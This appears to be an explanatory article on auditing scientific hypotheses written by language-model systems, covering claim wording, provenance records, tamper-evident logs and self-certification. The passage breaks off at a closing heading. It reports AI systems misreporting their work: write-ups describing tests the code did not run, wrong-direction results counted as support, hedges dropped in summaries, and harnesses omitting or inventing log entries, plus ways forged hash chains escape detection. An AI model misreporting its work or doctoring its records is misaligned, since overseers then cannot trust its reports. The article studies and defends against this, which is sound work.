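# Auditing scientific hypotheses written by language models: provenance records, evidence gates and self-certification

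## What hypothesis-writing systems produce and what an audit can show

A hypothesis-writing system is software that uses a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text) to turn a research goal into statements that scientists can test. Some also search the literature, analyse data, run experiments on a computer and write the paper. Many attach a record to their output, which may include the papers a sentence draws on, the code that produced a number, a score, and the checks that a sentence passed. In an audit, somebody who produced neither the statement nor its record examines both. The main question is how far a system's own records and checks can replace a test by something outside the system.

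Computers were generating hypotheses well before language models. In 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining two bodies of literature that no publication had connected, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). King's robot scientist Adam later formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robots. Adam expressed its hypotheses as logical formulas, so each had one exact meaning. A language model can write very quickly about almost any subject, but it writes prose, so the reader has to work out what a sentence asserts and what supports it.

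### From a research goal to a written hypothesis

Systems follow much the same steps, which *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes as planning, execution, synthesis and review. In planning, a model breaks the goal into smaller tasks, such as finding out what is already known about a disease mechanism. Search tools then return papers or passages close in meaning to a query, and the software copies them into the model's input. A paper that supports a treatment and one that refutes it mention the same treatment and symptom, so the search returns both without showing which is which.

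From this material the model writes candidate hypotheses, often dozens, and a ranking step selects among them. Google's Co-Scientist ranks them in a tournament. A language model compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes after a simulated debate, and each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do. A win raises the rating, and a win over a higher-rated rival raises it more. The rating therefore measures which hypotheses the judging model tends to pick. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that giving the system's reviewing component access to search tools prevented hypotheses that looked new but were implausible.

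Some systems then test their candidate hypotheses as far as they can on a computer. The model writes code, and the software runs it and returns any error messages so the model can try again. The system then writes a report, and often a second instance of a model criticises the draft. Rasheed and colleagues point out that this reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer. It can catch a contradiction in the draft but still miss a mistake made during planning.

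Hypothesis-writing systems differ considerably in what they give the reader. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that returns ranked hypotheses with literature citations and experimental protocols, along with a final research proposal for the scientist to review. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, starts from the name of a disease. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system outputs a suggested laboratory test and 30 ranked drug candidates with a report on each; people run the experiments, and an agent called Finch analyses the data. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, needs a dataset as well as a goal. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes runs of up to 12 hours that end in three or four reports, where every statement cites either a paper or a notebook of code. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and university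 partners, works only in machine learning, where the experiments are themselves programs. It is designed to produce a complete manuscript and its own automated peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

Nature published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers on the same day in May 2026. Nature Asia reported that both teams stressed that a scientist would always be in the loop. How much that scientist can check depends on what the system provides. Readers can follow the citations in a Co-Scientist proposal, and in a Kosmos report they can also open the code behind a number.

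### The terms, with one claim as the example

Suppose a system outputs the sentence "gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2". ZAP70 carries the instructions for an enzyme that relays signals from the surface of T cells, a kind of white blood cell. T cells release interleukin-2, a protein that makes immune cells multiply.

A *claim* is one statement, narrow enough to be true or false, that a system puts forward. It is a *hypothesis* until somebody establishes it. Its *provenance record* is the stored account of the sources, data, code, model and steps it came from. King wants every scientific claim to have such a record in machine-readable form, including the reasons for choosing each experiment, the remaining uncertainty, and which contributions came from people and which from machines. An *evidence identifier* is a fixed label in the record, such as "run 0147", for one measurement,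 passage or run. The system can cite the label in its claim, and a program can look it up.

Suppose the system cites a paper reporting that cells with more ZAP70 also release more interleukin-2. If the paper exists and was available to the system, the claim has *citation validity*. *Evidential support* is harder to get because the cited item, read as written, must give reason to believe the claim as worded. The fact that two quantities rise together is only weak evidence that one regulates the other. An experiment that switches the gene off and finds less interleukin-2 would be stronger evidence. The system might attach *support statistics* to that experiment. These are numbers that measure the evidence, such as a 40% drop, an interval from 25% to 55%, a sample of twelve and the error rate of the test. An *evidence gate* is a rule that stops the claim from advancing unless it meets stated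 evidence conditions, such as the interval excluding zero in two separate experiments.

In *self-certification*, the system that produced the claim, or a closely related one such as another copy of the same model, decides whether the claim passes. *External validation* is a test whose outcome the producing system does not control: new data, an experiment, or an independent replication, such as a laboratory switching off ZAP70 in fresh cells.

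An *unverifiable claim* is one whose records contain too little detail for an auditor to tell whether it is supported, such as a claim for which the report cites only "earlier screening data". It may still be true. *Claim drift* is an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the sources, code or experiments that supposedly back it. It occurs, for example, when the accepted claim is about human cells but the stored run used mouse cells and nobody has reconciled the two.

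### Four questions that people confuse

When somebody calls a machine-written claim "verified", they may have any of four questions in mind. For the ZAP70 claim, from weakest to strongest, these are:

1. Can a reader trace the claim to particular sources, data and code?
2. Does the cited evidence support the claim as worded?
3. Did the analysis run as the report describes?
4. Does ZAP70 in fact regulate production of interleukin-2?

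The questions are ordered by how much a "yes" helps someone who wants to rely on the claim. A "yes" to one question doesn't guarantee a "yes" to those before or after it. For example, a claim can be true even if there is no trace, and an analysis can run exactly as described but have no bearing on the claim.

A good record shows whether a reader can trace a claim to its sources, and a program can do most of this checking. Rasheed and colleagues define *provenance coverage* as the fraction of claims with a complete path back to sources. They distinguish it from *provenance soundness*, the fraction of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim, as judged by an entailment score above some threshold. A report could have perfect coverage and very poor soundness if every claim traced back to real papers that did not establish it.

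The record contains material for judging whether the evidence supports a claim, but a reader has to make that judgement. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist. The goal was to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. The new method raised accuracy but took 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the manuscript presented the result as improved training efficiency. The logs contained the code and results but no reason for treating higher accuracy as efficiency, and the evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

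In one run, Kosmos analyzed data from the brains of cooled mice and concluded that levels of certain molecules had risen because of recycling within cells rather than new synthesis. Mitchener and colleagues note that the dataset held only steady-state levels, and that deciding between those explanations takes measurements over time. A reader could follow every line of the run's notebook and miss the problem unless they already knew what such data can establish.

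Stored code and outputs help most in checking whether the analysis ran as described. The same evaluation of The AI Scientist found a plan to test a method under several cross-validation settings (different ways of splitting the data into training and test portions). Later versions of the code effectively tested only one setting, but the write-up still described them all. Anyone can find this mismatch by comparing the text with the code, provided the log comes from the machine that ran the code and not from the model's own summary.

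An analysis can run exactly as described and still use an inappropriate procedure. Finch's analysis of one Robin experiment gave a 7.5-fold effect for the drug ripasudil, while a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. The data come from flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time, and the analyst has to choose which cells to count. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that these choices differ between scientists and that Finch's results can differ between runs on identical data. Both analyses may have run as described. Complete records would let a reader compare the two procedures, but the reader would still have to decide which one was appropriate.

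No record can establish whether a claim is true. An evaluation of Kosmos gives a rough idea of how often claims with citations are inaccurate. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to reproduce each one or find support for it in the literature. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so this tested the statements more than the citations. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, so about one in five did not pass, although every statement had a citation. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature and 57.9% for statements that combined the two.

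The last figure matters most here because a new hypothesis is usually a combination of that kind, but it is also the least certain. The percentages fit a split of 55, 28 and 19 statements, and 11 correct out of 19 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 36% to 77%. Even when the experts accepted a statement, it had agreed only with existing data or papers. To test the ZAP70 claim, somebody would still have to perturb the gene and measure interleukin-2.

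### Why checking has become the limit

An average Kosmos run processes 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener and colleagues estimated that a run does the equivalent of about 4.1 months of expert work, assuming that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete an analysis notebook. That figure is also a fair first guess at how long it would take to check the whole run by hand, though the output took only half a day to produce. Citations shorten the check a great deal, since a reader can go straight to the few papers and notebooks behind the sentences that matter. Provenance records therefore make it easier to find out that a claim is wrong, which is probably the best practical argument for them.

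The saving would be larger if readers could tell which sentences to check. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, observe that language models answer in the same polished, confident tone whether they are right or wrong. They conclude that the effort of re-checking results, rather than the ability to generate them, now limits research with AI. Clumsy writing used to be a weak warning sign, but fluent software removes it. At the Kosmos error rate, an argument that rests on five statements would have all five right only about 32% of the time if errors were independent. They probably aren't, but the reader still has no easy way of knowing which of the five to doubt.

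The strain is visible at arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review). In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions. From 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. October submissions still rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

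These counts include papers of every kind, so they measure the workload of the people who check papers. They give little indication of how many machine-written hypotheses are in circulation or how many of those are wrong, though Boboris names AI tools as one cause of the increase. A cap on submissions does not make any single paper easier to check.

Rasheed and colleagues call a system auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them ($E_{\text{verify}} \ll E_{\text{generate}}$), using only the output, the provenance record and the cited sources. A system fails if reviewers have to re-run the experiments. This requirement is sensible for tracing and for reading citations, but it is less suited to checking whether an analysis ran as described, because re-running the stored code is often the most direct way to check that.

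Rasheed and colleagues measure audit effort as the average number of minutes an expert needs per claim, but a record that cites one favourable paper and omits two unfavourable ones is also quick to audit. To guard against this, they also measure the share of real conflicts between sources that the system reports, counting only sources the system retrieved. If the search misses a conflicting paper, no score falls, and an auditor will learn of the paper only by searching the literature independently.

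## Wording a hypothesis so that it can be checked

To check a report claim by claim, an auditor has to know where one claim ends and the next begins. Suppose a system writes: "ZAP70 emerges as a central regulator of interleukin-2 production through T-cell receptor signalling, making it a promising target in autoimmune disease." This reads as one finding but contains at least four claims:

- ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 production.
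- It does so by relaying signals from a receptor on the cell surface.
- It matters more than most other regulators (the word "central").
- A drug that acts on it would help people with autoimmune disease.

A paper could show that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 without providing evidence about autoimmune disease. If the system puts one citation at the end of a sentence that covers both, the auditor has to guess which claims it supports.

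Splitting a hypothesis into separate claims can also remove conditions from some of them. If the original sentence begins "in mouse cells", a program that splits it into four claims may attach those words only to the first. Each claim needs its own copy of the conditions.

### The fields of a claim

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) defines a hypothesis as a relation between variables in a context. In its example "Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue", the variables are VAV1 and interleukin-2 production, the relation is "regulate" and the context is immune tissue. The paper also tests the claim "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", which has no context. Neither example specifies whether the gene increases or decreases production.

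A vague verb such as "regulates" affects what counts as a test of a hypothesis. POPPER is a system that designs such tests and combines the results into one statistical verdict. For ZAP70, it proposed checking whether the protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway, whether the genes' activity rises and falls together across tissues, and whether ZAP70 variants are associated with immune changes. "Regulates" is loose enough to make all three checks look relevant, though none involves switching the gene off in a T cell.

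Here is the short ZAP70 claim again, field by field. The values on the right are invented, and an immunologist might well choose others.

| Field | Original sentence | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | ZAP70; production of interleukin-2 | Whether ZAP70 works; interleukin-2 released per living cell |
| Relation | "Regulates" | Switching ZAP70 off lowers release |
| Context | None | Human T cells from blood, in the 24 hours after stimulation |
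| Expected observation | None | A drop of at least 20% compared with matched cells |
| Refuting result | None | An interval for the drop that lies wholly below 20% |
| Strength | Flat assertion | Untested hypothesis |

The 20% threshold allows an experiment to refute the claim. If the claim were only that ZAP70 has some effect, anyone who found no drop could say that the effect was too small to detect. With the threshold, an interval of 5% to 15% for the drop refutes the claim, one of 25% to 55% supports it, and one of 5% to 45% leaves it open. The claim specifies "per living cell" because a treatment that simply kills T cells would also lower the total.

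Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, writes the same kind of claim as a formula, for a gene $g$ and the activity $Y$ of a pathway:

$$E[Y \mid do(g\uparrow), c] - E[Y \mid do(g\downarrow), c] > \delta$$

In context $c$, the average activity when an experimenter raises the gene's expression, minus the average when an experimenter lowers it, exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The experimenter changes the expression instead of merely observing cells that happen to have more or less of it.

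The direction of a predicted difference is easy to neglect. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Brain Researcher, their platform for running and reviewing analyses of brain-imaging data. One hypothesis was that schizophrenia alters connections between brain networks more than connections within them. A coding agent counted every statistically significant difference as support, regardless of its direction, so nearly every analysis appeared to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the error, but a human reviewer found it. After correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

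### A certificate for the research question

*FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026) requires a language model to fill in a Research Question Certificate before designing an experiment. The certificate defines the basic terms, lists the assumptions, describes a mechanism and identifies a tension that makes the question worth asking. It then gives the question, a hypothesis, the smallest decisive test, the expected observations and some quality scores. It also includes a "failure update rule", which names the assumption to revise if the test fails. For ZAP70, that might be the assumption that no other protein can do the same job.

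A program blocks any certificate that doesn't name an observation that would refute the hypothesis, doesn't summarize the mechanism, or scores below 3 out of 5 for either falsifiability or derivation from basic assumptions. Softer rules call for improvements, such as a more precise statement of where a mechanism stops working. If the certificate fails any rule, the model gets one attempt to repair it.

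Wang compared FirstResearch with three simple imitations of other research systems on ten topics, all about language-model agents. A DeepSeek model scored FirstResearch 4.76 out of 5 and the best imitation 4.32, and a Gemini model produced the same ranking. Without the certificate, FirstResearch's score fell to 0.92. That drop probably overstates the certificate's value, because the judge was scoring derivation, mechanism and falsifiability, which the certificate sets out.

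On the separate scores, the best imitation got 5.00 for falsifiability and FirstResearch got 4.90, so FirstResearch's lead came from derivation, mechanism and novelty. Every system passed the gate on every topic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gate catches bad questions. No human experts took part in the scoring.

One of the generated hypotheses is that once old skills overlap beyond some threshold, agents do worse by combining them than by learning a new one. The hypothesis doesn't include a value for the threshold, so if a test found no threshold, someone could still claim that it lay between the values tested, unless the certificate also fixed which values to test. A program can easily check that the field for a refuting result contains text, but judging whether that result would refute the hypothesis is much harder.

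### The ladder of claim strength

Even a well-specified claim can be too strong for its evidence. Li says that evidence *licenses* a claim when it provides the support that the claim requires in its field. A licensed claim can still be false, and scientists may have to withdraw it later. Li arranges claims on a seven-level ladder, from "AI proposed a possible mechanism" to claims about a usable drug or material. Chen and colleagues have a shorter table that pairs computed results with the overclaims their platform should block. The two fit together roughly as follows, with ZAP70 as the example.

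| Rung | Evidence that licenses it | Permitted wording | Still too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association in one dataset | A statistical link in that dataset | "In this dataset, cells with more ZAP70 release more interleukin-2" | "ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2" |
| Internally tested prediction | Accurate predictions for samples held back from the same dataset | "ZAP70 levels predict interleukin-2 release in held-back samples" | "ZAP70 is a clinical biomarker" |
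| Replicated result | The same result in independent data or another laboratory | "The link recurs in a second group of donors" | "Raising ZAP70 would raise interleukin-2" |
| Causal mechanism | Interventions with negative controls | "Switching off ZAP70 lowers interleukin-2 release in these cells" | "Blocking ZAP70 treats autoimmune disease" |
| Practical use | Evidence of safety and efficacy in that use | "Blocking ZAP70 helps patients with this disease" | The same claim for other diseases |

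Li judges that much of the evidence from AI science systems sits in the lower and middle part of the ladder, while public descriptions tend to place it nearer the top. One example is the statement that Co-Scientist discovered new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. Li would say instead that the system generated candidate drugs, that experts guided the validation, and that some of the drugs acted against tumour cells in particular cell lines. Li also wants each report to name the stronger claim that the evidence does not support, which here is a clinically validated therapy. This is useful because a title or figure can imply the stronger claim even when every sentence in the paper is careful.

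The ladder puts replication and causation on one scale, although they are separate matters. One laboratory might get good causal evidence by switching off ZAP70 once, with nobody replicating the result, while ten laboratories might replicate a correlation without establishing causation. Li partly allows for this by listing seven dimensions of support, including independence from the generating system, reproducibility and causal identification. An auditor would do better to record "causal, one laboratory" than to pick a single rung. Li's framework is conceptual, and it is an open question whether two auditors would put the same claim on the same rung.

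A claim can also outrun its source without changing rung. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, distinguish five ways in which this happens:

- **Relation:** an association becomes a cause.
- **Modality:** men who "may have been" more susceptible to a plague become men who were.
- **Scope:** a trial in children becomes a finding about patients in general.
- **Time:** a dated figure becomes a current one.
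- **Number:** a range of 1.5 to 2.0 for Ebola's reproduction number becomes 2.0.

Four language models scored a careful claim and a slightly stronger one against the same passage. When the instructions asked only about support, the models failed to score the careful claim higher in 47.2% of comparisons, counting ties as failures. Instructions to judge the strength of the wording cut this to 24.5%. An audit should therefore ask about strength separately, though this reduces the failures without eliminating them.

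### Claim cards and changing evidence

Brain Researcher keeps its fields in two records. A *commitment card*, written before the analysis, fixes the claim, the permitted alternative analyses, and the criteria for success and failure. A *claim card*, written afterwards, records the claim, its status and scope, the checks it passed and failed, and the evidence still needed.

Chen and colleagues print one card from an earlier project, for a model that predicts behaviour from brain connectivity with a correlation of 0.190. The claim passed two tests against chance but failed a third check, which required 70% of the correlation to remain after adjustment for demographics and IQ. The correlation fell to 0.105, or 55% of its original value. The card still lists the claim as "accepted" and notes the failure in the scope field. The card as a whole gives a fair picture, but anyone who copies only the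 claim and its status into a paper loses the most important caveat. Putting the adjusted figure in the claim itself would be safer.

New evidence can make a card out of date. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim as a separate record, which can also include the value taken from the evidence and what it was compared with. If later work contradicts the claim, the old version stays in the log and a new entry records the contradiction.

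*ClaimGarden* applies a similar idea to databases and papers that keep changing. The system links each claim to particular versions of its evidence and rechecks the claim after an update. Verifiers recommend a new state for the claim, a written policy determines the final state, and that state determines whether the claim may go into a manuscript. In a demonstration on protein structures, updates led to a narrower claim about structural coverage, and the system blocked another claim that presented a prediction as an experimental result. The system records who or what judged each claim, on which evidence and under which policy, but it expressly does not certify that the claim is true.

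### How hedges disappear

Even a carefully worded claim can be distorted as it passes from source to summary to report. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, call the usual failure *provenance laundering*, in which a speculation in a retrieved document becomes a fact in a summary, then an assumption in an analysis and finally a premise in a recommendation. They argue this without measuring it, but other work has looked at individual steps.

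Some caution is lost before a hypothesis-writing system starts. In abstracts on machine learning and language processing, *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. This is consistent with models editing out caution but does not prove it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion, though the study covered one model and one publisher. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Peters and Chin-Yee found that models tend to exaggerate and overgeneralise when they summarise research.

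The clearest measurement comes from *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), which uses 100 invented cases where several web pages repeat a claim that goes back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 cases. It then summarised each case, and the next step had to answer from that summary alone. The answer presented the claim as established in 76 cases, but in 3 when the researchers attached GPT-4o's own label to the summary.

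GPT-4o is an old model, but using one of the five best models in the study for the last step probably wouldn't help much, because it cannot recover a doubt that the summary left out. Those five models made the mistake in at most 5% of cases when they read the pages themselves.

Software can also record a guess as an observation. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe an agent that calls a "risk expert" tool, which is really another language model. The tool returns "High risk", and the software files the answer as an observation, just as it would a database result. They propose marking each tool as one that observes the world, computes from observations or generates text.

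### Fixed labels or free text

Jiao and colleagues also tested how best to pass a judgement from one model to another. When a stronger model supplied correct labels, four cheaper models accepted all 384 well-sourced claims and did not call any of the 400 weakly sourced claims established. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a data field. When the judgement was written in free prose that had to mention the claim's grounding, the cheaper models still called none of the weak claims established, but they accepted only 344 of the well-sourced ones because the writing model had added its own qualifications.

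Fixed labels pass on mistakes as reliably as correct judgements. When the labeller was deliberately poor, the cheaper models described 159 of 164 wrongly labelled claims as established. The label list also had no option for a claim backed by one sound source that other pages repeat, so the researchers added a count of independent sources to the record.

One label can also cover different findings. In Brain Researcher's schizophrenia study, three hypotheses were labelled "qualified". One had support in 18.8% of analyses and another in 26.0%. The third, about connections between networks, had support in every comparison under two ways of measuring connectivity and in none under two others. Chen and colleagues attach a note on where the support differs, because a reader who sees only "qualified" cannot tell that this last result depends entirely on the choice of measure.

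In the ZAP70 hypothesis, "decreases" is a good label because a program can compare it with the sign of a measured change. But the same label applies whether a cell never switches on the interleukin-2 gene or makes the protein and fails to release it, and telling these apart takes different experiments. Direction, cell type and status can therefore be labels, while the proposed mechanism should stay in prose beside them for a person to read.

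## Recording where a hypothesis came from and how it changed

A reader can't tell from even a well-worded claim whether an earlier version was narrower, which papers the model had in its context, or how many analyses failed before one worked. The system has to record these things as it runs, because nobody can reconstruct most of them afterwards.

### What to store

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what organisations should record when they build and run a language model. Its cases are a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, but much of the list also applies to hypotheses. A useful record for the ZAP70 claim would contain at least the following.

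| Item | What to keep | What an auditor can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | Whether the provider has changed the model since |
| Prompt and response | The full text of both | Whether the instructions pushed for a positive result |
| Retrieved items | The search query and the passages it returned | Whether the model had the paper that it cites |
| Data | The version, with a fingerprint computed from the file | Whether somebody has since removed donors |
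| Code | The version that ran | Whether the stored script produces the reported number |
| Random seed | The number that fixes the program's random choices | Whether a rerun splits the samples in the same way |
| Failed attempts | Crashes, null results and rejected hypotheses | How many tries came before the reported one |
| Wording | Every version, and who or what changed it | When "mouse cells" became "cells" |

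Recording the prompt can't replace recording the response. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a model may make different choices when somebody reruns the same steps.

Failed attempts affect how much evidence a success provides. If a system runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one. A record of only the successful analysis makes it look like the first try.

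Software can lose records of failed attempts without anyone intending it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that call tools on a model's behalf and usually write the log as well. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. These rejections left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and all of those logs looked complete.

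### Actions and reasons

Suppose a log shows that a system opened a paper on ZAP70 at 10:02, ran a script at 10:04 and wrote its claim at 10:05. The log gives only the order of these events. It does not show that the claim rests on the paper or the script, because the model may have used neither.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, separate what influenced an output from what supports it. A tool's result can change a decision without justifying it, and a false note in the system's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They also propose labelling each link in a record by its origin:

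- **Instrumented:** the software logged the link as it ran, for example that a script read a particular file.
- **Inferred:** a person or a model judged afterwards that the link exists, for example that a passage supports a claim.
- **Declared:** the agent itself asserted the link, for example by citing a paper.

These labels are worth keeping because most diagrams use the same arrow for every link, so a reader gives the agent's own claims as much weight as a logged file access.

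A model's written explanation of its choice is a declared link. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may not give the actual reasons for the choice. Wang and colleagues note that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions. To find out whether a passage mattered, somebody would have to rerun the step without it, probably several times because outputs vary, and see whether the claim changes. This would show only whether the passage influenced the claim, not whether it supports the claim. Some systems record support in a separate graph linking claims to sources, but a person or a model still has to judge whether each source supports its claim.

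### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV. Its formal specification, *PROV-DM*, has three basic concepts. An *entity* is a thing, such as a dataset or one version of a document. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

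In the example that runs through W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the record from the chart to a table of regional totals, then to the government dataset behind the table, and finds the name of the person who compiled the chart. A record for the ZAP70 claim might contain these statements:

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
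| run-0147 *used* donors-v2 | The analysis read version 2 of the donor data |
| result-0147 *was generated by* run-0147 | The analysis produced this result |
| run-0147 *was associated with* model-A | A language model was responsible for the analysis |
| claim-v1 *was derived from* result-0147 | The first wording came from the result |
| claim-v2 *was a revision of* claim-v1 | Somebody reworded the claim |
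| claim-v2 *was attributed to* Dr Silva | A scientist was responsible for the new wording |

PROV treats each revision as a new entity, so the old wording stays in the record. If claim-v1 is about mouse cells and claim-v2 leaves out the word "mouse", an auditor can see the change and whom to ask about it.

If result-0147 showed no effect of ZAP70, every statement in the table would still be true. As Wang and colleagues observe, PROV has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts", because it describes how things came about and doesn't compare what they contain.

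*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to systems built on language models. An AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, each tool use and model call is an activity, and prompts and responses are entities. To capture a tool's inputs and outputs, a programmer adds one line above its code. Separate software between the tool and the model saves each prompt, each response and the model's settings.

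The PROV-AGENT paper uses the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of metal, sensor data go to a physics model, which predicts how possible decisions would affect later layers. Another program scores the options, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the print. With PROV-AGENT, a scientist who finds a bad decision at layer 2 can trace it back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor readings, then trace forward to the later layers that depended on it.

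Souza and colleagues' evaluation was preliminary. They demonstrated the searches on a workflow that imitated the printing process, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation wasn't finished. They did not measure how often such searches find the cause of a real error. One search for the "reasoning behind the decision" returns the model's response, which has the same weakness as any other declared reason.

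### Making later changes visible

Anyone with access to a provenance file can edit it. In an *append-only* log, software adds entries at the end and never overwrites old ones. A *hash chain* lets auditors detect a breach of that rule.

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a different one. Designers of hash functions also try to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same code. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256 and build the chain as follows:

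1. The software writes the first event, adds the fixed word "GENESIS", and computes a hash of the two together.
2. For each later event, it adds the hash of the previous event and again computes a hash of the two together.
3. To verify the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from the first event and looks for the first hash that doesn't match.

Here is a log of three events, with invented hashes cut to four characters (real ones have 64).

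| Event | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes that switching off ZAP70 lowers interleukin-2 release by at least 20% | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Run 0147 finds a 4% drop, interval −8% to 16% | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Marks the hypothesis as refuted | b940 | 25fa |

Suppose somebody later changes event 2 to "a 40% drop, interval 25% to 55%". The new text might hash to e317, which doesn't match the stored b940. If they replace b940 with e317, the link from event 3 no longer matches. If they correct that link too, the hash of event 3 changes.

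A forger who controls the whole file can quickly recalculate every hash after the change, and the altered chain will then verify. To catch this, somebody outside the system needs a copy of the last hash, 25fa, from before the change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging hashes with an external timestamping service, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. An outside copy also helps detect events deleted from the end of the log. If a forger deletes event 3, the first two events still form a valid chain, so replaying it does not reveal the deletion, although Ojewale and colleagues state that it does. The auditor has to know from elsewhere that a third event existed.

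### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. If run 0147 crashed and the system wrote "40% drop" anyway, the chain would protect that number from later changes.

Cryptographers have long known about this limit. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect log entries that a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. The method authenticates each entry with a secret key and derives the next key by a one-way calculation, so an intruder can't work back to the keys for earlier entries. In a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey later added that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them.

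Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain by adding it to aider, a current programming harness, and making the harness write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, even though the harness left out the model's reply in 14 of them and added a sentence the model never wrote in the other 14.

Omissions are particularly hard to rule out. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, since it protects only the events that reach it. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that under some simple assumptions, no amount of signing or chaining can solve this problem. Their proof is about claims such as "a person approves every external email", but it also applies to failed experiments. Suppose that a system claims to have tested the ZAP70 hypothesis only twice, and its log contains two runs. The log would be identical if the system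 had run three tests and left one out, so no check of the log alone can confirm the claim.

A record kept by someone else can settle whether there were only two ZAP70 runs, as claimed. If the computing provider billed for three ZAP70 jobs, the claim is false. Confirming the claim is harder, because the auditor needs a record that would have shown any third run, including one on another provider's machines.

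Dai and colleagues built such a second record for programming agents. Software outside the harness logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the processes that ran and the files that changed. A program then compared the two records, treating anything found only in the outside record as an omission from the harness's log and anything found only in the harness's log as a fabrication or an alteration. In 84 runs for which the team had fixed the comparison rules in advance, the program found 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs.

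In a harder case, the harness changed a failed test into a pass before the model saw it, so the log of messages to the model also contained the false result. The process log still exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it recorded the test program's exit code. A laboratory instrument's own log might serve the same purpose, though it wouldn't show that somebody had loaded the wrong cells.

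Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 had nothing comparable.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

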